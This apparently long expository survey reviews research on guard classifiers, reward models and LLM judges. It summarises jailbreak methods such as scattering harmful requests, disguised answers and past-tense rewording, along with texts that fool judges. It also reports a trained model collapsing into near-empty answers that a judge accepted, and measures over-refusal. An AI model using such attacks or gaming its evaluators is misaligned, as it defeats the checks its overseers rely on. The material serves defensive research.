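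The researchers labelled three types of generated examples as negatives: harmless chemistry, harmless requests about other subjects, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry. Leaving out any one type made the classifiers worse. In early tests, they also reduced false alarms by finding harmless topics that a classifier blocked too often and adding examples of them to the next training run.

### Letting the classifier read the prompt and the answer together

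*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes of attack that got past the earlier design. One scatters the pieces of a harmful request through harmless text and has the main model put them together. The other makes the main model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could understand it without seeing the prompt.

More examples can't solve the second problem for a classifier that sees only the answer, because the information it needs is in the prompt. Anthropic addressed this with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. The researchers used their ordinary prompt classifier for this, without any special training.

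The researchers compared the designs by counting serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The older design had 13 in 695,000 attempts and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, which is about half the rate. With so few vulnerabilities, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about a quarter of the time. Three systems with exchange classifiers, including two later ones, had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. Chance would produce that result less than 5% of the time if the vulnerabilities were independent. However, the later systems also used newer models, and the researchers changed the target questions.

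The final system first screens everything with a probe, a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations that takes almost no compute. Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the data did not improve it, but this plateau wasn't a limit on what a classifier could achieve. Averaging the probe's score with a separate classifier's score caught substantially more attacks than either did alone, because the two made different mistakes.

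### One observed attack and a thousand variants

In an earlier Anthropic project, described in *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how much a developer can do after seeing a single example of a new attack. They took one successful example of each of six attack strategies and had a language model write up to 1,000 variants per strategy that kept the attack's style but changed the harmful goal.

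The researchers fine-tuned a guard classifier, Llama Guard 2, on these variants and on harmless prompts, and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. The attacks' average success rate fell from 12% without variants to about 1.3% with the maximum number of variants. When there were fewer variants, the researchers repeated examples to keep the training set the same size, so the improvement came from the new examples and not from longer training.

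Other defences gained less from the same data. Failure rates roughly halved for a filter based on text patterns and for a simple classifier based on numerical summaries of the prompts. A defence that adds protective text to each prompt hardly improved.

The 12% was largely due to a lack of data, since adding examples of the missing variants removed most of it. But every test attack used one of the same six strategies. Even the attacks that the researchers call "out-of-distribution" were new versions of these strategies, such as the same trick with a different code. The experiment shows that one example can be enough to cover much of a known kind of attack, but it provides little evidence about unknown kinds. To test those, researchers could train on five strategies and attack with the sixth.

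### Ten guard models on unfamiliar prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful aim as ordinary business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

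However, about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, so a model that rarely blocks anything would do much better on the public set. Young also reports each model's accuracy on all harmful and all harmless prompts, which makes it possible to estimate the results for harmful prompts alone. The ranges in the last two columns allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

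| Guard model | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

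The different mixes explain most or all of the 26-point fall for LlamaGuard-3-8B, but not the falls for the three best models. Qwen3Guard labeled far fewer of the new harmful prompts correctly.

Young suggests two explanations. The model's training data may have contained the public test prompts or close copies of them (contamination), which is plausible because the largest collection of jailbreaks in the test dates from 2022 and 2023. Or the model may have learned the typical style of public attacks rather than what makes a request harmful (overfitting). Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination.

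The new prompts may also be harder, since Young wrote them in styles that seemed likely to succeed. Two of the models in the table scored about the same on both sets of harmful prompts, which counts against this explanation, but their accuracy on the public set was already so low that it could not fall as far. Rewording the public prompts without changing their style or difficulty would help separate the explanations. A large drop in accuracy would point to contamination, while a small one would suggest that the models lack training on other styles.

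Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B may be better choices against new attacks because their accuracy fell least. But these two models labelled only about 65% of harmless prompts correctly, so they may do well on new attacks partly because they block so many prompts.

The same problem affects Young's finding that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones. LlamaGuard-3-1B labelled 58% of harmful prompts correctly, compared with 22% for the 8-billion-parameter version, but their error rates on harmless prompts were 36% and 3%. If every error is counted as a wrong label, and the scores for harmful and harmless prompts are assumed to follow equally wide bell curves, the larger model would catch about 78% of harmful prompts at the smaller one's false-alarm rate. For Google's ShieldGemma models,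 the same adjustment leaves the smaller version ahead, 45% to 38%.

### Merging data sets

Combining existing training sets is an easy way to add variety. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, merged four public sets into about 127,000 examples and had GPT-4o write the reasoning behind each label. They trained guard models on these explanations, then trained them further on examples that the models sometimes labelled wrongly.

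On six benchmarks of harmful prompts, the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner had an average F1 score of 81.1, compared with 78.0 for WildGuard. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and runs from 0 to 100. Almost all of the difference came from one benchmark, ToxicChat, whose training set was one of the four used to train GuardReasoner. The two models scored about the same on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, and GuardReasoner scored seven points lower on HarmBench.

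This pattern suggests that merging helps mainly on the kinds of prompt that the added sets cover. The evidence is weak because GuardReasoner also differed from WildGuard in its base model and training method. A direct test would train with the same method on each set separately and on all four together.

A newer version of a guard model can also get worse on some kinds of content, which an average over all topics could hide. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models on examples based on more than 150 real safety policies. LlamaGuard 4 caught 55% of unsafe messages on messaging platforms, up from 36% for LlamaGuard 2, but it caught 3% of violations under European data-protection rules, down from 60%.

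### The same case in five formats

A guard classifier may also have to check the records of agents that use tools, which look nothing like chat messages. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) presented 1,000 safety cases as prompts, answers, conversations, records of one agent's actions and records of several agents working together, which gave about 8,500 examples. They fine-tuned a small guard model (600 million parameters) and tested it on three benchmarks with unfamiliar record formats or safety policies.

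Besides the usual loss on labels, training used a contrastive loss, which pushes the model to represent versions of the same case similarly and different cases differently. Another loss penalised the model for being more or less confident than its accuracy justified.

| Model | Agent records | Agent records with a policy | Conversations with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard model, 0.6 billion parameters | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
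| Trained on the labels only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
| Full method, 0.6 billion parameters | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| Full method, 4 billion parameters | 67.1 | 65.8 | 74.7 |
| Full method, 8 billion parameters | 66.8 | 65.8 | 75.0 |

The full method raised the average F1 score in the table by 45 points, while using a model more than ten times as large added less than one. Pham and colleagues conclude that generalising to new formats depends more on the structure of the training signal than on model size. About 32 of the 45 points came from ordinary training on the new data, and the extra losses added the other 13. The new formats therefore mattered at least as much as the new training method.

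These scores don't show how many false alarms the models raise. If half the examples in a benchmark are unsafe, a classifier that flags everything has an F1 score of 66.7, close to the full method's scores on the two agent benchmarks. Results at a fixed false-alarm rate would show how much of the improvement comes from better distinguishing unsafe examples from safe ones.

Pham and colleagues' finding about model size is also consistent with Anthropic's. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic varied model size within one narrow subject at fixed limits on false alarms, whereas Pham and colleagues started from only 1,000 cases and tested unfamiliar formats. A larger model may make better use of plentiful data but still be unable to make up for kinds of data missing from its training set.

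### What to add when the classifier stops improving

When a guard classifier stops improving, the developer should first read a sample of the harmful examples it missed and the harmless prompts it scored as most harmful, because different errors require different additional training data.

If the classifier mostly misses new wordings of attacks already in its training data, the easiest fix is to generate more variants of those attacks. The developer can hold some variants out of training to see when adding more stops helping.

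If the attacks a classifier misses have little in common with those in its training data, more variants of the training attacks will probably help little, and the money is better spent on people or programs that look for new kinds of attack. One successful example of each new kind may be enough to start with, since a language model can write variants of it. The test set also needs kinds of attack that are absent from the training data, or the developer won't notice the next kind the classifier misses.

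When harmless prompts score so high that the developer can't lower the threshold without blocking too many of them, the most useful data to add is harmless prompts that resemble attacks. These should come from the subjects and styles that the classifier confuses with attacks, such as legitimate chemistry questions, because a large pool of everyday conversation won't train it to tell the two apart.

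A larger model makes sense if the classifier makes many errors on its training examples, or if the training set has the right kinds of example but the classifier lacks the expertise to judge them. For example, Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on difficult chemistry questions while catching the same share of attacks. Before paying for more data, the developer can test whether a larger model helps by training the next size up on the existing set.

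A larger classifier uses more compute per prompt, but it doesn't have to run on all traffic. In Anthropic's final system, the probe passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier. If the misses depend on information that the classifier isn't given, such as the prompt behind a disguised answer, the developer should change the classifier's input before adding data or using a larger model.

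## Training data for reward models and judges

Reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt in which people have marked the better one. The model gives every answer a score r, and training lowers the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The function σ, also used in the Egida experiments, turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that people prefer the chosen answer.

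Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. The chosen answer is "Canberra", and the rejected one is a well-written paragraph about Sydney. A reward model that favours long answers might score them 0.5 and 1.5. The difference is −1, so the predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred is 27%, and the loss is 1.31. If training changes the scores to 2 and 1, the probability rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. With scores of 3 and 0, the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05.

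A reward model fails on a pair when it gives the worse answer the higher score. In the example, the failure disappears at the second step but the loss keeps falling at the third, so the loss can fall without the failure rate falling. The loss also depends only on the answers in the training pairs, so it doesn't limit the scores of texts unlike those answers. A reward model may therefore give a very high score to nonsense that the training pairs don't include.

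### Fifteen million forum votes

People can label only so many pairs by hand. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, to build about 15 million pairs. They took two answers to the same post and treated the one with more net votes as better. They then trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and measured the loss on 12 test sets from other sources.

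Three of the test sets were adversarial. One contained answers with inserted factual errors, and the other two contained answers that read well but were irrelevant, incomplete or subtly wrong. On all three, the loss fell as a power law in the number of training pairs at every model size.

Results on the other sets were less consistent. On questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The smallest model improved on none of these sets, and the 7-billion-parameter model got worse on some of the harder ones. On sets that recorded subjective preferences, the loss soon levelled off or rose for models of every size.

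Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward model's weaknesses on the adversarial sets may come from too little training data. Their analysis of answer length supports this. The model was right 82% of the time from very early in training on pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer. Where they had preferred the shorter one, its accuracy started at 57% and improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. The model first learned to favor longer answers, which is usually correct, and needed far more data to learn the exceptions.

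The same bias may partly explain why more training data did not improve performance on subjective preferences. As training went on, the reward models relied less on length and formatting, while some of the people and models that labelled the test sets still favoured long, heavily formatted answers. But more data still brought no improvement after the researchers corrected for length and formatting, and they did not determine why.

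The falling loss on the adversarial sets doesn't show that the reward models would resist a system that searches for high scores, because the test sets are fixed and contain known kinds of flawed answers. Wang and colleagues did run a mild search. Their reward models picked the best of 256 answers from a chatbot, and another language model assessed the chosen answers. On one benchmark, these answers improved until the reward model had been trained on about 10 million pairs. On another, which tends to favour long answers, the largest reward model did best after only 600,000 pairs.

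Later training can also undo some of the gain. WorldPM was right about 90% of the time on the pairs with inserted factual errors. After the researchers fine-tuned it on three smaller preference sets, the resulting models were right 79% to 85% of the time, close to the rate for models fine-tuned on those sets without the forum data.

### Searching for high scores

Developers search for high-scoring outputs whether they use a reward model to select outputs or to train the main model. The more outputs they search, the more likely they are to find one that the reward model overrates. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

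In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided paying for thousands of human judgements by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the "true" scores and used it to label up to 90,000 training pairs. They then trained smaller reward models on those pairs and searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly.

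The simplest search is best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues describe the strength of the search by

d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

The quantity under the root is a standard measure (the KL divergence) of how far the selected answers are from the main model's usual output. The average gain in true score then closely followed

d · (α − β·d)

The constant α describes how well the reward model guides a light search, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation sets in. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true gain is 0.83 when the search covers 10 answers, peaks at 1.00 at about 150 answers, and falls to 0.66 by 60,000. If better training data halved β, the peak would double to 2.00 and occur at about 24 million answers.

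With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data gave higher true scores and less over-optimisation. Making four passes over the same data instead of one changed nothing, while four times as much data helped substantially, so the improvement came from new examples rather than longer training. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

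They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on ordinary test pairs resist search about equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. If that held in general, the falling loss in WorldPM would be stronger evidence that more data makes reward models more resistant to search.

### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing formula. They start from a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation s. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different answers, and a learner knows nothing about the rest. The best of N draws from a bell curve is only about s·√(2 log N) above average. The average gain in quality therefore can't exceed

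s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K caps how far the search may move the main model from its usual output (d² in the notation of Gao and colleagues), and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so more data doesn't help when there is little search, and vice versa. The researchers also proved that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit, even with noisy labels.

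Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained reward models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, then used each one to pick the best of n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each M, they recorded the highest true gain at any n. With the smallest reward model, a + b·√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a straight line in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

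Under this formula, each tenfold increase in data adds a little less than the one before. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by about 1.02, and raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. But a line in log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and under that line repeating the improvement would take only 150 million. With clean labels, √(log M) fitted the larger reward models better than log M by a statistically significant margin. The two curves are so similar over the measured range, though, that neither can be relied on to predict the effect of a thousand times as much data.

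The re-examination changes the practical advice in two ways. First, developers should expect slow but continuing gains from more comparisons, since the fitted curve has no ceiling. Second, the amount of search should depend on the amount of data. In the theory, K should grow in step with log M, so for best-of-n the number of answers tried, n, can grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A developer who increases n much faster risks over-optimisation.

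This evidence has several limits. The researchers enlarged the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the number of examples and their variety grew together. The search only picked among one chatbot's normal answers, and nobody trained a model to exploit the reward model. To reach each recorded peak, a developer would have to know when to stop, which in practice takes human labels or a better evaluator. Finally, the theory assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about any third answer, but every test answer in the experiment was new. The good fit therefore supports the formula more than the explanation behind it.

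### More comparisons from the wrong source

The extra comparisons in that experiment came from the same source as the test prompts. The effect of adding data is much less predictable when the data differ from the test.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on increasingly large subsets of four public preference datasets of about 30,000 to 200,000 examples each. More data improved accuracy on held-out test pairs from the same dataset. The largest improvement came from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where each doubling of the data raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%.

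On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, more data often didn't improve the score and sometimes lowered it. The source of the data had a much clearer effect. At every data size, UltraFeedback was the best training set for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

WorldPM found a similar effect when comparing forums to use as training data. With 800,000 pairs from each source, a reward model trained on StackExchange scored 84.4 on RewardBench, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board gave 83.3, so preferences learned from a narrow source can still apply elsewhere. It isn't obvious in advance which sources will produce such preferences, and the most efficient way to find out is to train on a small sample of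 each.

Shen and colleagues also swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs. With 30% of the labels swapped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. The researchers conclude that accuracy hardly suffers until 30% to 40% of the labels are wrong, but this understates the damage because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. For example, a model that falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

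The reason random errors do so little harm is that they make a reward model less confident without reversing its preferences. If people prefer answer A with probability q and a share e of the labels is swapped, A wins in the training data with probability

q·(1 − e) + (1 − q)·e

If q is 90% and e is 30%, that gives 66%, so A still has the higher score after training. But each label carries less information, so learning a small difference equally well takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons, or about six times as many when e is 30%. Aouad and colleagues also found that their curve kept its shape when noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was slightly worse.

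### Judges that accept empty answers

A judge can also supply the score that a model trains on. In a common design, the judge is given a question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and checks whether the two answers agree. Errors in such a judge distort the measured failure rate, and the model also learns from them.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that language-model judges can accept nearly empty answers as correct. They discovered this when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and wrote only short opening phrases, which the judge accepted. The researchers then tested many judges with ten nearly empty answers, each a stock phrase, a punctuation mark or a blank space. On average across five sets of questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of them and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%.

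Larger judges weren't reliably safer. Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters combined good accuracy with few false positives, while the 32-billion and 72-billion models accepted more near-empty answers. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote helped in some cases but made results much worse in others.

To fix this, the researchers took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 labelled answers. They had another model write step-by-step solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it as incorrect. Such a sentence typically describes what the solution will do without doing any of it. None of the ten test answers appeared in the new examples. The table compares three versions of one judge with 7 billion parameters. The last two columns give each version's accuracy on two ordinary tests of judging.

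| Training data | Average false positives | Highest for any answer and question set | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| The same plus 20,000 first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% | 84.4% |

The ordinary examples removed most of the false positives, even though their labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, which itself accepts most near-empty answers. The added sentences removed most of the rest, with almost no loss of accuracy. The false positives seem to come from a shortage of relevant training data. The original examples were mostly real attempts at an answer, so a judge trained on them had little training on answers with no content.

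Changing the judge's prompt also reduced false positives. When Zhao and colleagues left out the question, so that the judge saw only the two answers, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. Leaving out the question isn't practical when the judge needs it to understand the answer.

### A second look at the repaired judge

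The repair covered one kind of worthless answer, and Zhao and colleagues note that other patterns may need separate work. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) used an automated search to find many more short texts that judges wrongly accept. A judge counted as failing on a question if it accepted at least one text in the set. The repaired judge still failed on almost none of the questions with the original ten answers, but it failed on 2% to 10% with the new texts. It never failed when the new texts followed a real but wrong solution.

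The search was run against other models, so even the new texts were a fixed attack set for the repaired judge. A search run against the repaired judge itself might find more failures.

Li and colleagues then used their texts to train other judges. They sorted the texts into nine kinds and trained Omni-Judge, a mathematics judge, on different selections, keeping all other settings the same. The table shows Omni-Judge's false positives on texts found with other families of models.

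| Texts used in training | False positives | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 100% |
| 5, spread over the kinds | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| 10, spread over the kinds | 4.0% | 100% |
| 20, spread over the kinds as far as possible | 12.5% | 100% |
| 50, spread over the kinds as far as possible | 99.9% | 100% |
| The 10 that had worked most often | 98.2% | 100% |

Several kinds of text had only one or two examples, so the larger selections had to draw more from the common kinds. Two kinds supplied 41 of the 50 texts in the largest selection, and adding more examples of those kinds made the judge far worse on the others. With all 265 texts, the false positive rate was 32.3% when they were sampled without weighting and 10.0% when each kind had equal weight.

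The collapse at 50 texts may be specific to this judge and this collection, since each figure comes from one training run and a second judge showed no such effect. But among evaluators, it is the clearest case in which a larger set of known attacks did harm.

The researchers also tested whether such training makes a judge harder to fool when a model is trained on its verdicts. They trained a small model on mathematics problems ten times with an ordinary judge and ten times with one trained on the collected texts. On average, the ordinary judge wrongly accepted 655 of the roughly 8,000 answers in each run, and the trained judge wrongly accepted 42. Most of the wrongly accepted answers were empty. The trained judge rejected nearly all the empty answers, although the collected texts included none, so the benefit of its training carried over to at least one new kind of failure. The model being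 trained had only half a billion parameters, and a more capable one might exploit weaknesses in the judge that this one did not.

### Training reward models on altered answers

Reward models that score pairs can undergo adversarial training too. In February 2026, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin compared several kinds of adversarial training in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. During training, they altered an answer and added a penalty if the altered version scored higher than the original. They then tested the models by making small changes to a rejected answer until it scored higher than the chosen one or they reached 512 steps.

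The table shows how often these attacks succeeded against a reward model with 3 billion parameters. The column for inserted sentences uses a different criterion, under which an attack succeeds if adding an unrelated sentence to a good answer raises its score at all.

| Training | Random edits | Token swaps guided by the model's gradients | Natural word swaps | Inserted sentences | Accuracy on ordinary pairs |
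|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| With random edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| With guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| With inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Combined methods | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Each kind of training helped most against the attack it resembled. Combining them gave the best overall protection with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, which again suggests that covering more types of attack matters. But none of the training helped much against natural word swaps, which replace words with others that fit the context.

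Tamber and colleagues warn that a weak test attack would have made these defences look much better. For natural word swaps, combined training raised the average number of steps an attack needed from 49 to 83. If attacking every answer took exactly the average number of steps, a test that stopped after 60 steps would show the failure rate falling from 100% to zero, while a test with 512 steps would show no change. The training still had some value because it made attacks more laborious.

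Large amounts of ordinary preference data don't replace this kind of training. Tamber and colleagues also attacked three Skywork reward models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, each trained on 26 million pairs. Inserted sentences misled the largest model most easily, and the middle one was generally the hardest to attack. Because all three had the same amount of data, the comparison shows only that a larger model didn't make better use of it against attacks. It doesn't show what the 26 million pairs contributed.

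The researchers then used their reward models to train chatbots. Those trained with the more robust reward models changed less from their starting point, and another language model preferred their answers slightly more often (46% of the time against 39% to 43%, with the rest ties). This was true even of a reward model whose adversarial training was so strong that its loss on ordinary pairs was worse than the original's, so a developer choosing by loss alone would have rejected it. That result counts against Gao and colleagues' idea that equal loss means equal resistance to search.

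### When an evaluator stops improving

Part of a plateau in a reward model's measured accuracy may come from the people who labelled the test. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which two labellers agreed on 73% of pairs. If each labeller gives the majority view with probability a, two of them agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 73% then means that a, the chance that a labeller picks the majority view, is about 84%. A perfect reward model, which always predicts the majority view, would still disagree with about 16% of the test labels if one person labelled each pair. More training data cannot lower that error rate, but using the majority label from three people for each test pair would lower it to about 7%. A developer whose reward model has levelled off near 80% accuracy should therefore relabel part of the test set before buying more training pairs.

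This calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard and that the majority is right. Some disagreements are differences of taste, such as whether short or long answers are better. More labels then measure how people are divided but don't produce a correct answer for the reward model to learn. Developers can write more specific instructions for labellers, train the reward model to predict the division, or leave such pairs out of the measured failure rate.

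More training data mostly averages out random labelling errors, but not biases that labellers share. If most labellers prefer confident answers even when they are wrong, a larger data set teaches the reward model that preference more exactly, and a search for high-scoring answers will find confident wrong ones. More labelled pairs from the same people would not improve the level at which the reward model's performance plateaus, but a smaller number checked by experts or against known answers could.

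A plateau may also result from how the graph is drawn. On the curve fitted by Aouad and colleagues, the step from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons accounts for about a tenth of the total gain from 600 to 300,000. That stretch looks almost flat on a linear horizontal axis but rises nearly as steeply as the rest on a logarithmic one. Flat stretches can also end, as they did at about 2,000 comparisons for Gao and colleagues. In WorldPM's largest training run, the training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs.

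A developer can check whether the existing data has become repetitive by training on 10% to 25% of it, the range that Shen and colleagues recommend reporting. If the smaller set gives the same results on unfamiliar tests, more data of the same kind is unlikely to help, and the budget is better spent on pairs that contradict whatever shortcut the evaluator has learned. A reward model that favours length needs pairs in which the short answer is right, while a judge that accepts empty answers needs examples of them labelled as wrong. The evidence from Omni-Judge suggests adding a few examples of many kinds rather than many examples of the easiest kind to collect.

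A reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs can level off while its resistance to search still improves, or the reverse, so the developer has to measure search separately. The developer can have the reward model pick the best of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 answers, and have people rate the winners without seeing the scores. If additional training data moves the peak in human ratings to a larger number of answers, the data helped, even if accuracy stayed flat or fell. If the peak stays where it was, the developer can still limit the search to that number, which prevents further over-optimisation without new data.

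## How to tell a structural flaw from missing data

Five tests can help a developer find out why a failure rate has stopped falling, but none can prove that a flaw is structural.

### Fine-tuning on a small dose of the failure

The inoculation test, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2019, starts with a model that does well on an ordinary test and badly on a challenge test. The tester fine-tunes the model on a few challenge examples until its accuracy on ordinary data stops improving, then runs both tests again. (In *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), the similar name refers to a different technique, in which training prompts ask for an unwanted behaviour so that the model doesn't learn to show it unasked.)

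Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- The model now does well on both tests. The original training data probably lacked such examples.
- Neither result changes. The model probably has a weakness that these examples can't fix.
- The model gets worse on the ordinary test, whether or not it improves on the challenge. The two data sets conflict in some way, or the model has learned a trick.

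All three occurred in their experiments. Most of these used models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two challenge sets added an irrelevant phrase, such as "and true is true", to the second sentence. For one model, training on 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the original training data, closed over 90% of the gap between ordinary and challenge accuracy on both sets, and ordinary accuracy stayed high.

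Fine-tuning on misspelled words closed very little of the gap, even for a version of the model that also processed words letter by letter. Fine-tuning also barely changed the gap on a set with very long first sentences, but one model's original gap there was only 2.5 points.

The third outcome came from a set of questions about quantities. Training on a hundred examples closed the whole gap for one model, but its ordinary accuracy fell substantially. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from so few examples, and Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could correctly label more than 80% of the set. For instance, 35% of the examples had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the same label.

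### How a shortcut can look like a cure

The reading test with the Super Bowl passage has a similar weakness, because the misleading sentence always comes last. Fine-tuning on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap, but the model may only have learned to ignore the last sentence. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, checked this with another model by shuffling the sentences. After fine-tuning on 700 examples, the model's score rose by 10.3 points on the original challenge but by only 4.9 on the shuffled one. About half of the gain seems to have depended on the misleading sentence's position. The paper doesn't mention keeping the fine-tuning examples out of the test, so both gains may be too high.

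Models trained to resist prompt injection can learn shortcuts too. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and counted how often a model refused each. The original Llama 3 refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After training with a defence called StruQ, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second. In attack data, the injected instruction often comes late in the prompt, so the model can do well in training by rejecting whatever comes late. Some of these refusals may be close to the intended behaviour, since such defences are meant to make a model ignore added instructions, but a second question from the user is not an attack.

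A tester can look for shortcuts with two matched sets of prompts, one of harmless prompts that share the surface features of the training attacks and one of attacks that lack those features. A fix should lower failures on the attacks without raising refusals on the harmless prompts. Li and colleagues built harmless sets to test for shortcuts based on position, suspicious words and unfamiliar topics. Adding a single word common in attacks raised refusals by up to 50%.

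### The inoculation test on chatbots

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, in effect ran an inoculation test on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model refused all 100 harmful requests in their usual form, but it failed on 74% of them when an attacker had 20 attempts to reword each one in the past tense. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 394 reworded versions of 50 requests, paired with refusals, and tested it on the other 50.

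The researchers also mixed the refusal examples with ordinary conversations. When refusals made up 2% of the mix, the failure rate fell to 24%, and the model refused 6% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. At 5%, the failure rate was zero, but the model refused 22% of those requests. At 30%, it refused 61%. The number of refusal examples was the same each time, so the extra refusals of harmless requests came from having fewer ordinary conversations, about 900 in the 30% mix compared with 19,000 in the 2% mix.

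It looks like missing data caused this failure and developers can control the side effect of adding that data. But the harmless requests in the test matched the harmful ones in topic, not tense. A model that had learned to refuse questions about the past could still do well on them, so the test should also have included harmless history questions.

In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) repeated the fine-tuning on four other models, using mixes with 5% and 30% refusals. The table shows the rates before fine-tuning and after each mix.

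| Model | Failures: before → 5% → 30% | Refusals of difficult harmless prompts: before → 5% → 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% → 21% → 3% | 28.9% → 50.8% → 80.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% → 47% → 0% | 12.9% → 38.8% → 98.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% → 0% → 0% | 70.5% → 89.0% → 94.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% → 21% → 8% | 43.5% → 57.9% → 91.8% |

Every model could learn to refuse the reworded requests, but Qwen did so largely by refusing almost everything that looked suspicious. Gemma's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 72% to 43% with the 5% mix. If the inoculation test had measured only failures, all four models would have appeared nearly fixed.

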